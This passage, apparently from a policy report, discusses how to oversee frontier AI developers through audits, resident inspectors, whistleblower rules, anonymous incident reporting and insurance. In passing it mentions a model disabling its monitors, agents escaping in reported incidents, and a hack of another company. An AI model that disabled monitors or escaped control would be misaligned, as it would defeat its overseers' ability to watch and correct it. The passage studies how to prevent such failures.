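- plant flaws that the safety team didn't choose, and see whether the checks catch them (the system level)
- find out whether the entry's owner has ever removed a model's access, and what happened next (the governance level)

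The first kind of audit gives the most direct evidence of danger but is expensive and can delay a release. Governance audits are cheap but can miss technical failures completely. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident procedures but failed to fix a known software flaw, which attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who checked only the documents could have passed the company.

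Auditors' independence conflicts with their access to information. A lab's own auditors can work inside its secure systems, but outsiders may see this as the lab assessing itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but the lab has to share its most sensitive information or accept a shallower audit. Outside firms may also want to sell the lab other services. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief auditor bring in outside specialists and control what each one can see. They suggest separate tiers of access, or secure rooms where specialists can read documents but not take them away.

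Research on ordinary companies gives some reason for optimism. Matthew Ege (2015) found that companies with more competent and independent internal auditors were less likely to commit misconduct such as accounting fraud. This correlation may not be causal, since a well-run company may both hire good auditors and avoid fraud. Fraud is also easier to audit than misalignment, because accounting has settled rules and auditors have seen many past cases.

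Large listed companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet have internal audit departments. Microsoft's 2025 frontier safety framework is subject to internal audit, but outsiders don't know how deeply the auditors examine it or what they have found. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues reported little evidence that frontier developers had any form of assurance covering compliance with their safety frameworks.

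From 2028, Illinois will require developers to have an outside audit every year and publish a redacted copy of the report, including each way they fell short. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the Illinois audits check whether companies follow their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get an excellent audit, while one with a more ambitious framework has to publish a list of failures.

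### Inspectors who work on site

Some regulators place their own staff inside the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and bank supervisors keep teams at the largest US banks. An inspector who worked at an AI lab every day could compare a register entry with the lab's logs, attend the meeting where staff scored the risk, and notice when a warning disappeared between drafts. No government is known to have placed permanent inspectors at an AI developer. Outside evaluators such as METR have had increasingly deep access, but for particular reviews and on terms the developer agreed to.

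Inspectors can be on site and still fail to recognise a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the pressurised coolant. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the regulator should have found the problem. Its inspectors had seen some signs, such as acid deposits and filters clogged with rust, but had not understood how serious they were.

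Inspectors can also become too friendly with the people they inspect. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had deferred too much to banks before the financial crisis. Regulators can reduce this risk by rotating inspectors, which is easier when there are dozens of sites. AI experts are few, and they move between government, research and industry. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, for example, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

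### Staff who report a danger

Employees have access that outside inspectors lack. SB 53 bars developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning that managers left out of the register could therefore still reach the board.

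California's whistleblower protection is narrow. Late amendments reduced the number of people it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who found that a model was disabling its monitors might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, which is hard to establish for someone who has only noticed an odd pattern in a model's behaviour. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

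Whistleblowing is also a last resort, because it usually means accusing an employer. Aviation has a less confrontational system, which began after a crash in 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

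The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. The regulator agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will write down their own mistakes when doing so protects them. Nobody knows how many crashes it has prevented. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file.

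California's incident reports lack the most important part of this design, which is protection from enforcement. The public can't request the reports, but the law gives developers no immunity for what they report, and the attorney general, who might sue them, can see it. An AI version of the aviation system would send reports to a body with no enforcement role and protect anyone who reported promptly and honestly. If OpenAI had reported its 80 incidents to such a body, other labs might have learned how agents were escaping, and OpenAI would have had less reason to keep its descriptions vague.

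Anonymity would be much harder to preserve than in aviation. Thousands of airline crews fly the same routes, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed report about a model's escape might identify the lab immediately. If immunity covered the Hugging Face hack, a reckless developer could avoid responsibility for harming another company by filing a report. The aviation system limits this problem by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI reporting system would need similar exclusions, and developers would certainly argue about whether they cover a badly designed test.

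### What insurers will and won't cover

An insurer has a financial reason to read a risk register carefully. It can charge a careless company more, require safeguards as a condition of cover, or refuse to pay if the company lied on its application. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, for example, inspected the boilers it insured because it lost money whenever one exploded.

Some insurers now cover AI failures that are fairly common and limited in size. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through the Lloyd's of London market that cover companies when their AI tools perform worse than expected. A policy might pay for the resulting losses if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. But Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025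 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

Insurers worry most that many customers could suffer the same failure at once. If an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, it expects to pay $100 million a year. In 19 years out of 20, it will pay between about $80 million and $120 million, so it can safely charge each customer $13,000 a year. If all 10,000 companies instead use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance a year that one flaw in the model makes all of them claim, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But when the flaw appears, the insurer owes $10 billion, about 77 years of premiums.

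For a catastrophe, the insurer has the same problem as the developer in Shavell's argument, because it can't lose more than it has. In the earlier example of an AI catastrophe with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an insurer with $50 billion in capital could lose at most $50 billion.

| | Insurer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Most that can be lost | $50 billion | $10 trillion |
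| Expected yearly loss | $250 million | $50 billion |
| Value of a safeguard that halves the chance | $125 million a year | $25 billion a year |

Even if the insurer offered its entire capital as cover, a premium based on its own expected loss would reflect only 0.5% of the expected damage. A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe for $200 million a year would lower the premium by only about $125 million, less than the safeguard's cost, even though it would prevent expected damage worth 125 times that cost. Pooling wouldn't solve this, because all US property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1 trillion in capital, a tenth of the damage in the example. Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for an AI catastrophe is therefore plausible, and Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* treats it as a message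 to insurers as well as investors.

Insurers also lack data. Josephine Wolff's *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) argues that insurers did little to improve their customers' computer security, partly because they didn't know which safeguards reduced losses. Cyber insurers had years of claims to learn from, whereas an insurer pricing the risk of misalignment would have to rely on the developer's own tests and estimates.

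Exclusions could still improve registers indirectly. A company that loses its cover for AI failures has to bear the losses itself, so its finance staff may rank those failures higher and ask more questions about them. This would help most with failures the company could survive.

Governments sometimes pay for losses above the insurers' limit, as the United States has agreed to do for terrorism since 2002. Doing the same for AI would give victims of a catastrophe a better chance of compensation, if the government survived it. But unless the government charged developers for the cover, taxpayers would bear the largest losses and developers would have even less reason to count them. To set a fair charge, officials would need their own estimate of how likely each developer was to cause a catastrophe.
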